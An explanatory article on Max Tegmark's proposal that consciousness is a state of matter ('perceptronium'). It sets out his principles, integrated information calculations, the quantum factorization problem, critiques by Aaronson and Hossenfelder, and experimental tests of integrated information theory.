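# Perceptronium: Max Tegmark's proposal that consciousness is a state of matter

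## What Tegmark proposed

Perceptronium is the name that Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives to the most general substance that has subjective experience. He proposed the idea in a preprint in January 2014, and the journal *Chaos, Solitons & Fractals* published the finished paper, *Consciousness as a state of matter*, in July 2015. Tegmark conjectures that consciousness depends on how particles are arranged, much as the difference between ice and water does, and that physicists could therefore find out which measurable properties distinguish conscious matter. He starts from integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi devised for networks such as the brain, and extends it to any quantum system. He and his critics disagree mainly about how much information matter can integrate, whether physics alone can distinguish a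 conscious system from its surroundings, and whether it matters what a mind is made of.

In *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2014), Tegmark looks for properties that every conscious system must have, rather than offering a full theory of consciousness. He accepts that a system might have all of these properties and still feel nothing, so they can rule out consciousness but not establish it. In a *New Scientist* article with the same title, he compares them to low compressibility, which every liquid has but a brick has too. This approach is in some tension with his hope of picking out conscious observers from the equations of physics, which would require sufficient conditions as well.

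### The hard problem and the "hard fact"

Tegmark begins with what he calls the "hard fact" that some arrangements of particles, such as a brain, have experiences, and others, such as a pillow, do not. He then asks which properties of an arrangement determine whether it has experiences. He does not try to answer what the philosopher David Chalmers called the "hard problem", the question of why physical processes come with any experience at all.

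Tegmark argues that consciousness is a question for physics. A human body contains about 10²⁹ quarks and electrons. If someone could track them all and found that they obeyed the known laws exactly, a non-physical soul would have no effect on what the body does. If they did not obey those laws, some other force must be acting on them, and physicists could study it like any other force. The ingredients cannot explain the difference between a conscious person and food either, since a person's body is made of rearranged particles from food. The interview series Closer To Truth lists the proposal under "monisms" in its catalogue of theories of consciousness. In *Tegmark's State of Matter*, it quotes him as saying that he may not add any "secret sauce" to the physical world.

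A dualist could accept most of this and still hold that experience is something extra that accompanies certain arrangements of matter under a separate law. The dualist would still want to know which arrangements those are, which is Tegmark's question too.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this narrower question the "Pretty-Hard Problem" in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, a May 2014 blog post that Tegmark had helped to provoke. Aaronson thinks that no scientific theory can solve the hard problem, because one can always imagine a world with the same physical facts and no experience. He knows of no such barrier to working out which systems are conscious, but he does see a difficulty in checking the answer. Nobody can measure consciousness directly, so a theory must agree with common sense on the easy cases (people are conscious, rocks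 are not) before anyone relies on it for the difficult ones. Tegmark's "hard fact" is a pair of such easy cases. Tegmark later arranged the questions in a pyramid in his book *Life 3.0*, which *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (Ding, Wei and Xu, 2023) reproduces. The bottom layer contains questions about intelligence, the next asks which physical features separate conscious from unconscious processes, and the top asks why anything is conscious. The 2015 paper belongs to the second layer.

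He blurs the line, though, with a phrase he has used for years, that consciousness is "the way information feels when being processed in certain complex ways". Readers took this for a poor answer to the hard problem. In *[Link] Consciousness as a State of Matter (Max Tegmark)* (2014), a thread on the forum LessWrong, ChrisHallquist asked why information processing should feel like anything from the inside. An anonymous participant answered, "Because it does." The participant added that charged particles attract or repel, that some particles have mass, and that every explanation eventually ends with the way the universe works.

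The comparison with charge is limited because charge is a property of single particles, and physicists can state its effects in a short, very exact law. On Tegmark's view, what makes processing conscious is a property of enormous arrangements of particles, so the brute fact would have to be a law linking patterns to feelings, and nobody has written that law. The anonymous participant also said that a reduction that stops short of fundamental particles deserves suspicion, and the reduction in Tegmark's phrase stops well short of them. ChrisHallquist's complaint against the phrase therefore seems fair, but it does little to undermine the search for necessary conditions, which physicists can continue without knowing why processing feels like something.

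### What Tononi supplied and what was missing

According to Tononi, a conscious system must have a large repertoire of possible states, so that being in one of them carries a lot of information. This information must also form a unified whole, because if the system could be split into nearly independent parts, each part would be a separate subject, unaware of the others. Tononi measures this unity with a quantity called Φ (phi). His definition of Φ has changed over the years and differs from Tegmark's.

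The two demands are in tension. In an epileptic seizure, huge numbers of neurons fire in step. They are closely connected but carry almost no information, just as a hard drive whose bits must be all zeros or all ones stores only a single bit. In deep sleep, by contrast, the neurons stay healthy but influence one another less. Tononi's theory offers an explanation for unconsciousness in both cases. It also offers a reason why the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, seems to contribute nothing to experience, which is that signals there run mostly one way, with little feedback.

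Experiments also support the idea. Tononi, Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and others stimulated people's brains with a magnetic pulse, recorded the electrical response and computed an index from it. Tegmark reports in *New Scientist* that people who were awake or dreaming had comparably high scores, while people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia scored much lower. Two patients with locked-in syndrome, who were awake but could not move or speak, also scored as conscious. These results are good evidence that something like integration accompanies consciousness in human brains, but they do not show how to apply the idea to an octopus or a computer.

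Tononi makes a stronger claim than Tegmark needs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of information, so having enough of it is sufficient for consciousness. Aaronson attacks this sufficiency claim but allows that a large Φ may be one necessary condition among many. Tegmark calls it controversial that integration is sufficient but rather obvious that it is necessary, at least if experience is unified. A critic who finds an obviously unconscious machine with a large Φ therefore has an argument against Tononi, but not yet one against Tegmark.

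Tegmark finds a more basic gap in Tononi's theory, which starts from bits, while physics has only moving particles. He accepts that the positions of some electrons in a memory chip can be read as a bit, because they determine whether a tiny capacitor is charged, and that the positions of some sodium ions in a brain can be too, because they determine whether a neuron is firing. But he knows of no principle that allows these interpretations and rules out others. Aaronson runs into the same difficulty when he asks whether to compute Φ for a brain using one on-or-off variable per neuron, updated every millisecond, or firing rates, or levels of neurotransmitters. He counts this among the "merely practical" problems, but Tegmark considers it fundamental, because someone looking for consciousness in an arbitrary lump of matter can't rely on neuroscience to identify the variables.

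Tegmark therefore sets bits aside and starts with two objects from quantum mechanics, the density matrix and the Hamiltonian. The density matrix, ρ, is a table of numbers that describes the state of a system, including any uncertainty about it. The Hamiltonian, H, is a second table, which gives the system's possible energies and determines how ρ changes with time. Tegmark supposes that we are given only ρ and H for the whole world, with no labels to show which numbers belong to a brain or a chair.

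Finding a brain in a quantum system requires a factorization, which is a way of dividing the system's space of possible states into subsystems. There are many ways to do this. For example, a physicist can treat light in an empty box as a set of neighbouring regions that pass energy to one another, or as a set of waves of different lengths that each vibrate undisturbed. Quantum theory alone gives no reason to choose one over the other. Tegmark uses the term "quantum factorization problem" for the question of why people perceive a world of objects in space.

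### From gas to perceptronium

Physicists can classify ordinary substances with a few measurements, without knowing which atoms are present. A substance with effectively infinite viscosity is a solid, and anything else is a fluid. A fluid that resists compression is a liquid, and one that does not is a gas. There may be many kinds of consciousness, just as there are many kinds of liquid, but physicists can still study what all liquids share. Tegmark wants to find quantities that would identify conscious matter, as viscosity and compressibility identify water as a liquid. Measuring those quantities in a system could at least rule out consciousness without asking the subject.

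Tegmark builds up to conscious matter by adding one property at a time. Solids can store information, but gases and liquids do not keep it. A name engraved on a gold ring lasts for years, while one traced on a pond disappears within a second. A good memory is a solid-like substance that is also easy to rewrite. It has many stable states, like a landscape with many valleys where a ball can come to rest. Its capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of stable states, so a memory with 256 of them stores 8 bits.

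The physicists Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli coined the word computronium for the most general substance that can process information as a computer. Its future state must depend in some complicated way on its present one. Tegmark takes this to mean that its atoms are less ordered than those of a rigid solid but more ordered than those of a liquid or gas. Perceptronium stores and processes information as computronium does, but its information also forms a whole, and its changes come largely from within.

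The steps in the analogy are less distinct than they look. A commenter in the LessWrong thread pointed out that even solid gold changes above absolute zero. It slowly deforms under load, and its crystal grains grow. Tegmark could answer that these changes compute nothing of interest, but he would then need a definition of "complex dynamics" that separates a processor from a slowly deforming gold ring, and the analogy does not provide one.

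### The principles

Tegmark turns these properties into four conditions that he conjectures are necessary for consciousness. He uses the everyday objects in the last column to show how each property can be missing.

| Principle | What a conscious system must have | An object that can lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Substantial capacity to store information | A raindrop |
| Integration | No division into nearly independent parts | A sand pile |
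| Independence | Substantial independence from the rest of the world | A cogwheel |
| Dynamics | Substantial capacity to process information | A boulder |

Integration concerns how strongly a system's parts are connected to each other, and independence concerns how strongly they are connected to their surroundings. An ice cube in a drink counts as one object because its parts are connected more strongly to each other than to the water around them, and Tegmark expects a conscious system to stand out from its surroundings in a similar way. Dynamics matters to him partly because he calculated that any quantum state can contain very little integrated information at a single moment. He concludes that the processing has to be integrated, and not just the stored information.

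Tegmark uses "autonomy" to mean the combination of dynamics and independence. An autonomous system changes a great deal, and mostly from within. Clocks and diesel generators are highly autonomous but store almost no information, another example of why no single condition is enough.

The commenter lukeprog objected on LessWrong that autonomy had never been part of his concept of consciousness. He thought a larger program could contain conscious subroutines that had no autonomy, and for him the question was whether a thing can suffer, not whether it can act. Tegmark's condition is weaker than this objection suggests. It concerns where a system's changes come from and does not require agency, so a dreaming person meets it. But a subroutine controlled entirely from outside would not, and Tegmark gives no independent argument that such a subroutine must lack experience. He might reply that such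 a dependent part belongs to the larger system and shares in whatever that system feels, but this would follow from his principles and so could not be evidence for them.

The utility principle holds that an evolved conscious system records mainly information that is useful to it. It differs from the other principles in that a system could be conscious without satisfying it. Tegmark uses it to explain why evolution might have produced the other properties. The preprint's abstract lists utility as one of five principles, but the published paper's abstract lists four and omits utility, which fits this distinction better.

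### Is consciousness a state at all?

The phrase "state of matter" helped make the paper famous, but it needed explaining at once. The American broadcaster PBS told readers in *Physicists Say Consciousness Might Be a State of Matter* that Tegmark did not mean a small bundle of liquid sloshing deep in the brain. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder raised more serious doubts in *Consciousness and Physics from Scratch*, a May 2014 post on her blog Backreaction.

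She complained that Tegmark hardly pursues the idea after a rather vague introduction. In the preprint's source file she had found a discarded title that she thought more informative, "Space, consciousness and the quantum factorization problem". She is largely right. Tegmark does return to the physics of materials in his discussion of integration, where he models a magnet at different temperatures and asks whether the conscious part of the brain is close to a phase transition. But most of the later mathematics deals with ways of dividing up quantum systems. It does not produce a counterpart of viscosity with a threshold above which matter counts as conscious, and the principles use the word "substantial" where such a number would go. In his conclusion, Tegmark acknowledges that he has explored what the viewpoint implies but has not solved the problem of consciousness.

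Hossenfelder also objects to treating consciousness as a thing or a property of a thing. She argues that "consciousness", like "leadership", is a noun that stands in for a verb. Leadership consists of somebody leading somebody, and in the same way, consciousness consists of A being aware of B, where B may be A itself. We call A conscious when we have evidence that it is aware of many Bs.

Part of this objection is to the title. In *New Scientist* Tegmark calls consciousness a process that can occur in certain physical systems, and uses "perceptronium" only for the matter in which it occurs. The state is therefore a state of the matter, and the dynamics principle already excludes anything that never changes. Even if consciousness is a relation, we can still ask about the things it relates. Dissolving is a relation between a solvent and what it dissolves, and chemists can still ask what a liquid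 must be like to act as a solvent. Tegmark can likewise ask what A must be like to be aware of anything.

Tegmark gives no account of B. None of his four necessary conditions refers to anything the system is aware of, and independence favours systems that their surroundings barely affect. Utility comes closest, since useful information is mostly about the outside world, but he does not count it as necessary. Late in the paper he divides the world into a subject, an object the subject wants to predict and an environment containing everything else. He uses this division to work out what an observer can know about the object, but he takes for granted that the subject is conscious.

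## How much information can matter integrate?

Tegmark's integration condition needs a measure of how strongly the parts of a system depend on one another, and he takes one from information theory. The entropy S of a system, in bits, measures how uncertain its state is. One fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and two separate coins have 2. If someone cuts a system into parts with entropies S₁ and S₂, the parts share the mutual information

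I = S₁ + S₂ − S.

For two independent coins this gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If the coins always land the same way up, the pair has only two possible outcomes, so S = 1 and I = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Anyone who sees one coin then knows how the other landed.

A larger system can be cut in many ways, and some cuts separate parts that share almost no information. Tegmark defines the integrated information Φ as the value of I at the "cruelest cut", the one that makes I smallest. In classical physics, a single bit can share at most 1 bit of information with everything else, so Φ could never exceed 1 bit if a cut could separate one bit from the rest. He therefore compares cuts of a fixed size, most often cuts into equal halves.

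### Storing versus integrating

Tegmark starts with the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet. His version has 2,500 atoms on a 50 × 50 grid, each pointing up or down and each tending to line up with its neighbours. When the magnet is very hot, the atoms ignore each other and Φ is 0. When it is frozen, they all point up or all point down, so the whole magnet holds 1 bit and Φ is 1. Near the transition between these extremes, the atoms form patches that agree internally. Each patch that straddles the cut contributes about 1 bit, so Φ grows like the length of a straight cut across the grid, which is the square root of the number of atoms n. That is about 50 bits in a magnet that could store 2,500. (For a three-dimensional magnet Tegmark gives the cube root of n, but his own reasoning points to n^(2/3), because the cut would be a plane.)

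Error-correcting codes integrate more information. Such a code permits only some strings of bits, chosen so that a reader can repair a damaged string. The Hamming(8,4) code permits 16 of the 256 possible strings of eight bits, so it stores 4 bits. Any two permitted strings differ in at least four places, so someone who loses any three of the eight bits can work them out from the other five. Cutting off three bits therefore gives I = 3 + 4 − 4 = 3. In the even split that gives the lowest I, each half has an entropy of only 3 bits, and I = 3 + 3 − 4 = 2.

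| Eight-bit system | Bits stored | Φ with three bits cut off | Φ at an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bits | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| All bits alike | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strings with an even sum | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Hamming(8,4) code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Tegmark found that 16 strings picked at random beat the Hamming code when he split the bits evenly, but not when he split off fewer of them. For long strings, random codes come within a couple of bits of the classical maximum of n/2 for n bits. The best number of strings is about the square root of the number possible, so, roughly speaking, half the bits have to store information and the other half have to integrate it. A code with very few strings stores too little information for its parts to share, while a code that permits every string has no redundancy, so its bits are independent.

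A physical system can embody a code if its energy landscape has one valley for each permitted string. Ordinary computer memory has a valley for every string, so it stores as much information as possible but integrates none of it. Keeping only the 16 valleys for the Hamming code's strings halves the storage and integrates the information that remains. Cooling then corrects errors, because a system jostled by heat slides back to the bottom of its valley.

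### The integration paradox

Random codes require very long descriptions. The builder has to specify which strings get a valley, which takes about 2^(n/2) × n/2 bits for a code of n bits. A brain with 10¹¹ neurons, wired as a random code, would integrate about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits. But the number of bits needed to describe it would have more than ten billion digits, far exceeding the roughly 10⁸⁹ particles in the universe.

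Real brains seem to use something simpler. The biophysicist John Hopfield modelled memory as a network of neurons that influence each other in pairs. Given a partial or faulty pattern, the network settles into the nearest one it has stored. With the usual learning rule, n neurons can store at most about 0.14n patterns. Once settled, the network's state identifies one of these patterns, so it holds at most log₂(0.14n) bits. Tegmark drops the factor 0.14 and gets 37 bits for 10¹¹ neurons; keeping it gives about 34. Φ cannot exceed this limit. The network's connections could store a few terabytes, but very little of that information is active at any moment.

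Tegmark calls this the integration paradox, since conscious experience seems to contain far more than 37 bits. He sees three ways out:

- The brain uses a cleverer code than Hopfield's.
- People are conscious of much less at any instant than they think.
- The definition of integrated information needs changing, or another principle beside it.

Tegmark cites estimates that the senses deliver about 10⁷ bits per second and that a person is aware of only 10 to 50 of them. The figure of 37 bits falls inside that range, but this is only a loose comparison, because the range is a rate of input and the 37 bits are the content of a single state.

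A cleverer code also looks more plausible than the enormous description suggests. Codes with no pattern need a description that long, but a code that follows a rule can have a short one. Tegmark proposes looking at rule-based codes and searching for error correction in the brain. Aaronson points to low-density parity-check codes, in which each output depends on only a few inputs, yet every large set of outputs depends heavily on every large set of inputs. Nobody has shown that neurons use such codes, but the 37-bit limit applies only to one model of memory.

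### The quarter-bit ceiling

Quantum mechanics at first seems to allow more integration. An entangled pair of qubits (quantum bits) is in a definite state as a whole, so its entropy S is 0, while each qubit on its own is completely uncertain and has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits, twice what two classical bits can share.

But Tegmark lets the cut follow any factorization, not just the one into the two original qubits. Take two spins in an equal superposition of "both up" and "both down". One can also describe the pair by whether the spins agree and whether the two terms of the superposition have the same sign. Mathematically, each of these properties is a qubit, just as each original spin is. In these terms, the entangled state is "agree, same sign". Both new qubits have definite values, so they share no information and Φ = 0.

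Ordinary correlation disappears in the same way, because Tegmark allows parts that cut across the obvious ones. Suppose two spins always agree, with even odds of both being up or both down. The pair can be described by whether the spins agree and whether the first is up, instead of by each spin separately. The spins are certain to agree, and the first is equally likely to be up or down, so knowing one fact doesn't help predict the other. The same thing happens in classical physics. Tegmark's example is an atom of heavy hydrogen, in which no particle is fully independent of the others, but the motion of the atom's centre of mass is fully independent of its internal motions.

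Finding Φ now means, in principle, searching through infinitely many factorizations, but a theorem makes the search finite. *Maximally and minimally correlated states attainable within a closed evolving system* (Jevtic, Jennings and Rudolph, 2011) examines how correlated or uncorrelated the two halves of a closed quantum system can become. It proves that their mutual information always reaches its minimum where the density matrix ρ is diagonal, and therefore amounts to a list of ordinary probabilities. The proof enlarges the set of states until it is convex. The sum of the two parts' entropies is concave on the enlarged set of probabilities, so its minimum lies at a corner. Every corner is a reordering of the original list, so there are only finitely many to check.

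The problem then becomes one of arranging numbers in a grid, where the rows are the states of one part and the columns are the states of the other. For two qubits, the most integrated state that Tegmark found has probabilities 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. Each part then has probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, with an entropy of 0.918 bits, and the whole has an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. This gives

Φ = 2 × 0.918 − 1.585 = 0.252 bits.

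The grid also helps explain why larger systems integrate less information. Equal probabilities that fill a rectangle describe two independent parts. In the 2 × 2 grid, two of them fill a row and four fill the whole grid, but three cannot form a rectangle. Four qubits, split evenly, give a 4 × 4 grid, where three fit in one row and Φ is zero. Among equal probabilities, the largest Φ now comes from five, arranged in rows of three and two, and it is only 0.171 bits. Larger grids offer more ways to come close to a rectangle, and Tegmark's values of Φ fall to 0.042 bits for 20 qubits.

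The theorem about diagonal states and the formula for two qubits are both proved. Tegmark also states without qualification that no quantum state of any size can hold more than about a quarter of a bit of integrated information, but this is a well-supported conjecture. He relies on a numerical search, supported by an informal argument, for the claim that the most integrated states have equal probabilities, and the values he lists stop at 20 qubits. Even finding the best arrangement is hard in larger systems. Jevtic and colleagues cut the 720 orderings for a 2 × 3 grid down to five, but about 12,000 remain for a 4 × 4 grid. They explain in *Quantum Mutual Information Along Unitary Orbits* (2011) that no simple rule identifies the best arrangement, because a change can lower the entropy of one part while raising that of the other.

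Tegmark concludes that neither a better code nor the assumption that people are aware of very little information can resolve the paradox, since everyone is aware of more than a quarter of a bit. The only remaining option is to change the definition, so he turns to the dynamics principle.

### Which cuts should count?

Hossenfelder, on Backreaction, doubts the step that produces the quarter bit, which is to measure integration by minimizing it over all unitary transformations, the changes that quantum theory allows. If the transformation physically alters the system, the result is a different system, and its low integration does not show that the original's is low. If it only changes the description, it should act on the Hamiltonian too and no observable quantity changes, so she sees no reason to look for the minimum.

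Tegmark clearly means a change of description, and he considers all such changes because he wants to start from ρ and H without labels, which leaves no way of dividing the system privileged. But he demanded integration because independent parts would be separate subjects, unaware of each other. That reason applies much more strongly to the two halves of a brain than to a "part" defined by whether two distant spins agree, since nobody has any reason to think such a part could be a subject. The quarter-bit result therefore seems to be more an objection to this choice of cuts than a limit on what brains can do.

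Later quantum versions of IIT mostly avoid the problem by taking the parts as given. In *Towards Quantum Integrated Information Theory*, Zanardi, Tomka and Campos Venuti (2018) consider a network of quantum systems that changes step by step. They examine how each group of nodes constrains the past and future of other groups, and how much of this structure survives when they cut the network in two and replace the severed connections with noise. Their Φ is the distance between the structures before and after the cut, not a number of bits. An entangled pair gets Φ = 3/4, even if nothing happens to it from one step to the next. Since these dynamics are trivial, much of the difference from Tegmark's zero seems to come from fixing the parts. They mention the option of minimizing over all possible factorizations, which would be much more stringent and very hard to compute.

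Zanardi and colleagues also describe a network in which one interaction couples all the qubits at once, making Φ grow exponentially with size. In their preliminary simulations, interactions between pairs of qubits produced much less integration. Tegmark found a similar pattern in classical codes, where strong integration was possible in principle but pairwise connections produced little.

Albantakis, Prentner and Durham (2023), in *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism*, object that the 2018 version does not reproduce the values of classical IIT for systems that behave classically. Their own measure does, and it also starts from given units. It covers mechanisms inside a system, such as quantum logic gates. They leave the integration of a whole quantum system for later work.

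Tegmark also changes course in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016), where he returns to classical systems and asks how badly two separate processes, one for each part, would approximate the way the whole system evolves. He sorts hundreds of possible measures by how they quantify this error and finds only a handful with the properties he wants. For most of that handful, Φ can grow in proportion to the number of bits. The result still depends heavily on where the system is cut. If a system only swaps the contents of its two halves, integration is large across the cut between the halves but zero across a cut that keeps each swapping pair together. Other dynamics, which he constructs at random, stay highly integrated under every cut.

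These cuts only sort existing bits into two groups, so the paper neither proves nor corrects the quantum ceiling. It also departs somewhat from Tegmark's original aim of finding conscious systems without first deciding what the bits are. *Computing Integrated Information* (2016) makes a different criticism, that his quantity is closer to what IIT calculates for a single mechanism than to its Φ for a whole system.

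### Is integration the right condition?

Even a perfect measure of integration might not measure consciousness. In his 2014 post, Aaronson describes a machine that multiplies a list of n numbers by a fixed matrix, which amounts to evaluating a polynomial at n points. Any group of outputs depends on any group of inputs as strongly as it can, which is why error-correcting codes in CDs and DVDs use such polynomials. By Tononi's formula, a version of the machine has a Φ equal to half its information content. With n around 10¹⁴, its Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain, though the machine only does arithmetic.

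Aaronson had to change the machine to get a definite answer. Tononi's formula adjusts for the size of the parts, and in the original machine every cut tied for the lowest adjusted value, which left Φ undefined. Aaronson repeated some rows of the matrix, which reduced the mixing by about half, and the formula then gave a large Φ. He took this as a sign that the definition is fragile. Pruss (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory doesn't seem to get integrated information right*, separates IIT's measure of integration from its claim that integration is consciousness. If the measure is faulty, Aaronson's counterexamples may not refute that claim.

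*Giulio Tononi and Me*, by Aaronson, reports that Tononi instead sent a 14-page reply that set aside quibbles about versions of Φ and accepted that simple networks of this sort would be conscious. In a later exchange with Virgil Griffith in *Integrated Information Theory*, Aaronson accused Tononi of using intuition selectively. Tononi counts the cerebellum's low Φ as a success, since the cerebellum seems to be unconscious, but he tells critics to ignore their intuitions about grids of logic gates. The two cases differ somewhat, because we judge the cerebellum partly by what people report about their experience, and a grid cannot report anything. But without such reports, nobody can check IIT in the cases where it is most surprising.

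Machines like Aaronson's are consistent with Tegmark's weaker claim, but they make his condition less useful. Error correction is his main model of good integration, and he suggests that human consciousness may have evolved as an accidental by-product of it. If a DVD player's decoder integrates information that well, the condition excludes fewer devices than one might hope.

A critic would need a conscious system with little integration to refute the claim that consciousness requires integration, and Tegmark's own calculation implies that the human brain is one. The brain is a quantum system, so by his first definition its Φ is at most about a quarter of a bit. Either that definition is wrong or consciousness does not need substantial integration of this kind. This challenges his principle more directly than anything in Aaronson's post.

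### Tests on human brains

The Cogitate consortium ran the largest experiment on IIT so far, comparing it with global neuronal workspace theory. Workspace theory holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part, whereas Tononi places consciousness mainly at the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on predictions and on what would count as failure, and researchers committed to neither collected and analysed the data (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*).

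The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The team recorded brain activity with functional MRI in 120 of them, with magnetic sensors outside the head in 102, and with electrodes inside the skull in 34 patients. They tested three predictions:

- **Where the content is.** The team could read both the category of an image and the direction a face was pointing from the back of the cortex. From the prefrontal cortex they could read the category, but mostly not the direction. Adding prefrontal data did not improve the readings, as IIT predicted.
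- **How long it lasts.** Some electrodes at the back of the brain, 25 out of 657, stayed active for as long as the image was visible, which fits IIT. The direction of a face, however, faded there after half a second. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the bursts at both the start and the end of an image that workspace theory predicts.
- **Which areas synchronize.** IIT predicted sustained, high-frequency synchrony between areas at the back of the cortex. The team found only brief synchrony, mostly at low frequencies.

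The missing synchrony is the most serious result for IIT, because the theory ties consciousness to how a network is connected. But Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested where and when each theory predicts activity, and that IIT's mathematical core is hard to test directly. A supporter could place consciousness in a different part of the brain and keep Φ. The team also could not simply have computed Φ from the recordings, because the computation required for IIT's official measure grows faster than exponentially with the amount of information in the system. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about Tegmark's weaker claim.

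*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, written after these results came out, blames the measurements more than the theories. The consortium has released *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, so other groups can now examine the data themselves. For the next round, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) set out experiments on monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Tononi is a co-author.

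## Can physics mark off a conscious system from its surroundings?

Neuroscientists who test a theory of consciousness already know where the brain is. Tegmark wants to find it using only the density matrix ρ and the Hamiltonian H of the whole world, so he has to explain why we perceive the world as divided into some parts rather than others. He calls this the quantum factorization problem and notes that physicists had hardly studied it. Light, for example, can be divided into regions of space or into independent waves. Signals pass between the regions but not between the waves, and the division into regions matches what everyone perceives.

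Even a single oscillator can be divided into independent parts. If it has eight evenly spaced energy levels, numbered 0 to 7, each number can be written in binary. Level 6, for example, is 110, or 4 + 2 + 0. The energy is then a sum of contributions from three qubits, worth 4, 2 and 1 units, that do not interact. Yet people see an oscillator such as a pendulum as one thing. Tegmark thinks the reason must lie in how such a system interacts with the rest of the world, but distinguishing the system from the rest of the world already requires choosing a factorization.

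Tegmark hopes that a criterion for observers will break this circle. Hugh Everett, who proposed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, assumed only that observers can record information, and inferred that measurements would look random to them. Tegmark wants to add integration, independence and dynamics to that assumption, and infer that observers would perceive objects in space.

In the LessWrong thread, byrnema asked whether Tegmark meant that conscious minds divide the world this way, or that physicists must divide it this way to find the minds. Luke_A_Somers took him to mean the second. Tegmark asks both questions, and they need different answers. Another commenter, cousin_it, suggested that evolution explains what minds perceive: an animal whose genes benefit from catching rabbits may evolve eyes that see rabbits and not waves. That is plausible, but it assumes a factorization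 that already contains animals and rabbits.

### Objects within objects

Tegmark starts with the simpler task of finding ordinary objects. People perceive objects in a hierarchy that runs from quarks to galaxies. A drink, for example, contains ice cubes, which contain molecules. He defines an object's robustness as the energy per part needed to break it up, divided by the energy per part needed to break up the larger object that contains it. A water molecule is robust because pulling it apart takes far more energy than melting the ice around it. All ten types of object he lists have a robustness of at least 10.

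Some of these objects can be found from the formula for H. In an atom of heavy hydrogen, the interaction between the electron and the nucleus has only about a hundred-thousandth of the energy inside the nucleus. Someone who had never heard of nuclei could find this one by sorting the variables in the formula into two groups that interact as little as possible. But that formula already lists the positions and momenta of three particles, and the problem Tegmark is trying to solve starts without such a list.

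### Why independence alone freezes the world

For the general case, Tegmark writes the Hamiltonian as

H = H₁ + H₂ + H₃.

H₁ acts only on the first part of the world, H₂ acts only on the second, and H₃ is the interaction between them. If H₃ were zero, the parts would be parallel universes, unable to communicate. Tegmark planned to choose the factorization that makes H₃ smallest, divide each part again in the same way, and stop when no further cut leaves a small interaction. He hoped this would reproduce the hierarchy of objects.

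Tegmark proves that H₃ is always smallest in the energy eigenbasis, which describes a system in terms of its states of definite energy. He measures the size of a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Changing the factorization doesn't change the size of H, so making H₃ small means making H₁ and H₂ large. As with the theorem about ρ, the best choice lies at a corner of a convex set. Here every corner is a matrix with the system's energies along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

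The remaining step is to arrange the energies in a grid so that each is as close as possible to a row number plus a column number. The energies 0, 1, 2 and 3 fit a 2 × 2 grid exactly, with 0 and 2 for the rows and 0 and 1 for the columns, so the two parts don't interact at all. The energies 0, 1, 2 and 4 don't fit exactly in any order, so some interaction always remains. Hossenfelder read an early version of the paper and reported on Backreaction that it contained a conjecture at this step. The published proof covers systems with a finite number of states.

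The plan fails because the theorem implies that the most independent parts would never change. In the most independent factorization, H₁, H₂ and H₃ are all diagonal, so they commute, meaning that the order in which one applies them makes no difference. As a result, the surroundings can gain information about a part's energy but not about anything that changes. Decoherence then destroys superpositions of different energies. A quantum system needs such a superposition to change, because a state of definite energy stays the same forever.

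Each part of the world therefore settles into a state in which nothing happens. Tegmark calls this the quantum Zeno paradox, after the quantum Zeno effect, in which very strong coupling to the surroundings can stop a system from changing. In a finite world, change would eventually resume, but the wait grows exponentially with the size of the surroundings.

If the world were divided into the most independent parts possible, those parts would never change. A baseball does change, because its own Hamiltonian depends on its momentum while the external forces on it depend on its position, and position and momentum don't commute. Dividing the world into familiar objects therefore doesn't make the parts as independent as possible.

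### Moving without decohering

Tegmark next adds the dynamics principle. Maximizing the speed of change is not enough, because the fastest state combines only the lowest and highest energies, so a system of any size just flips a single bit back and forth. A state spread evenly over all the energies is slower by a factor of only about 1.7 and allows much more complicated behaviour.

Tegmark needs a system that changes quickly but hardly decoheres, and a moving object is one example. If the density matrix ρ describes an object's position, its diagonal entries give the probability of finding the object at each place, and its off-diagonal entries describe superpositions of different places. About 10²⁵ air molecules hit a bowling ball every second, and a single hit destroys a superposition of places more than roughly an atom's width apart. The hits have almost no effect on a ball that is already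 in one place. Its density matrix is close to zero except for a small spot on the diagonal, and as the ball rolls, the spot slides along the diagonal. H₁ can therefore produce rapid change even when H₃ is large.

This allows Tegmark to put a number on autonomy:

A = τ_ind / τ_dyn.

The dynamical time, τ_dyn, is roughly how long the system takes to perform an elementary operation such as flipping a bit. The independence time, τ_ind, is roughly how long the system takes to exchange a significant amount of information with its surroundings. A system with a large autonomy, A = τ_ind/τ_dyn, can perform many operations between disturbances.

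Tegmark calculates the autonomy A for a system of b qubits coupled to one qubit outside. The system has 2ᵇ evenly spaced energies and behaves like a particle moving around a ring of 2ᵇ points, with a coupling strength that depends on the particle's position. Each additional qubit halves the dynamical time and quadruples the independence time, so autonomy grows as 2³ᵇ. Ten more qubits multiply it by about a billion. Part of this growth comes from his choice to keep the gap between energies fixed, which means each new qubit doubles the range of energies. The rest comes from the spot on the diagonal, which becomes exponentially small compared with the whole matrix. He expects exponential growth for other interactions too, though surroundings of one qubit are a very limited test.

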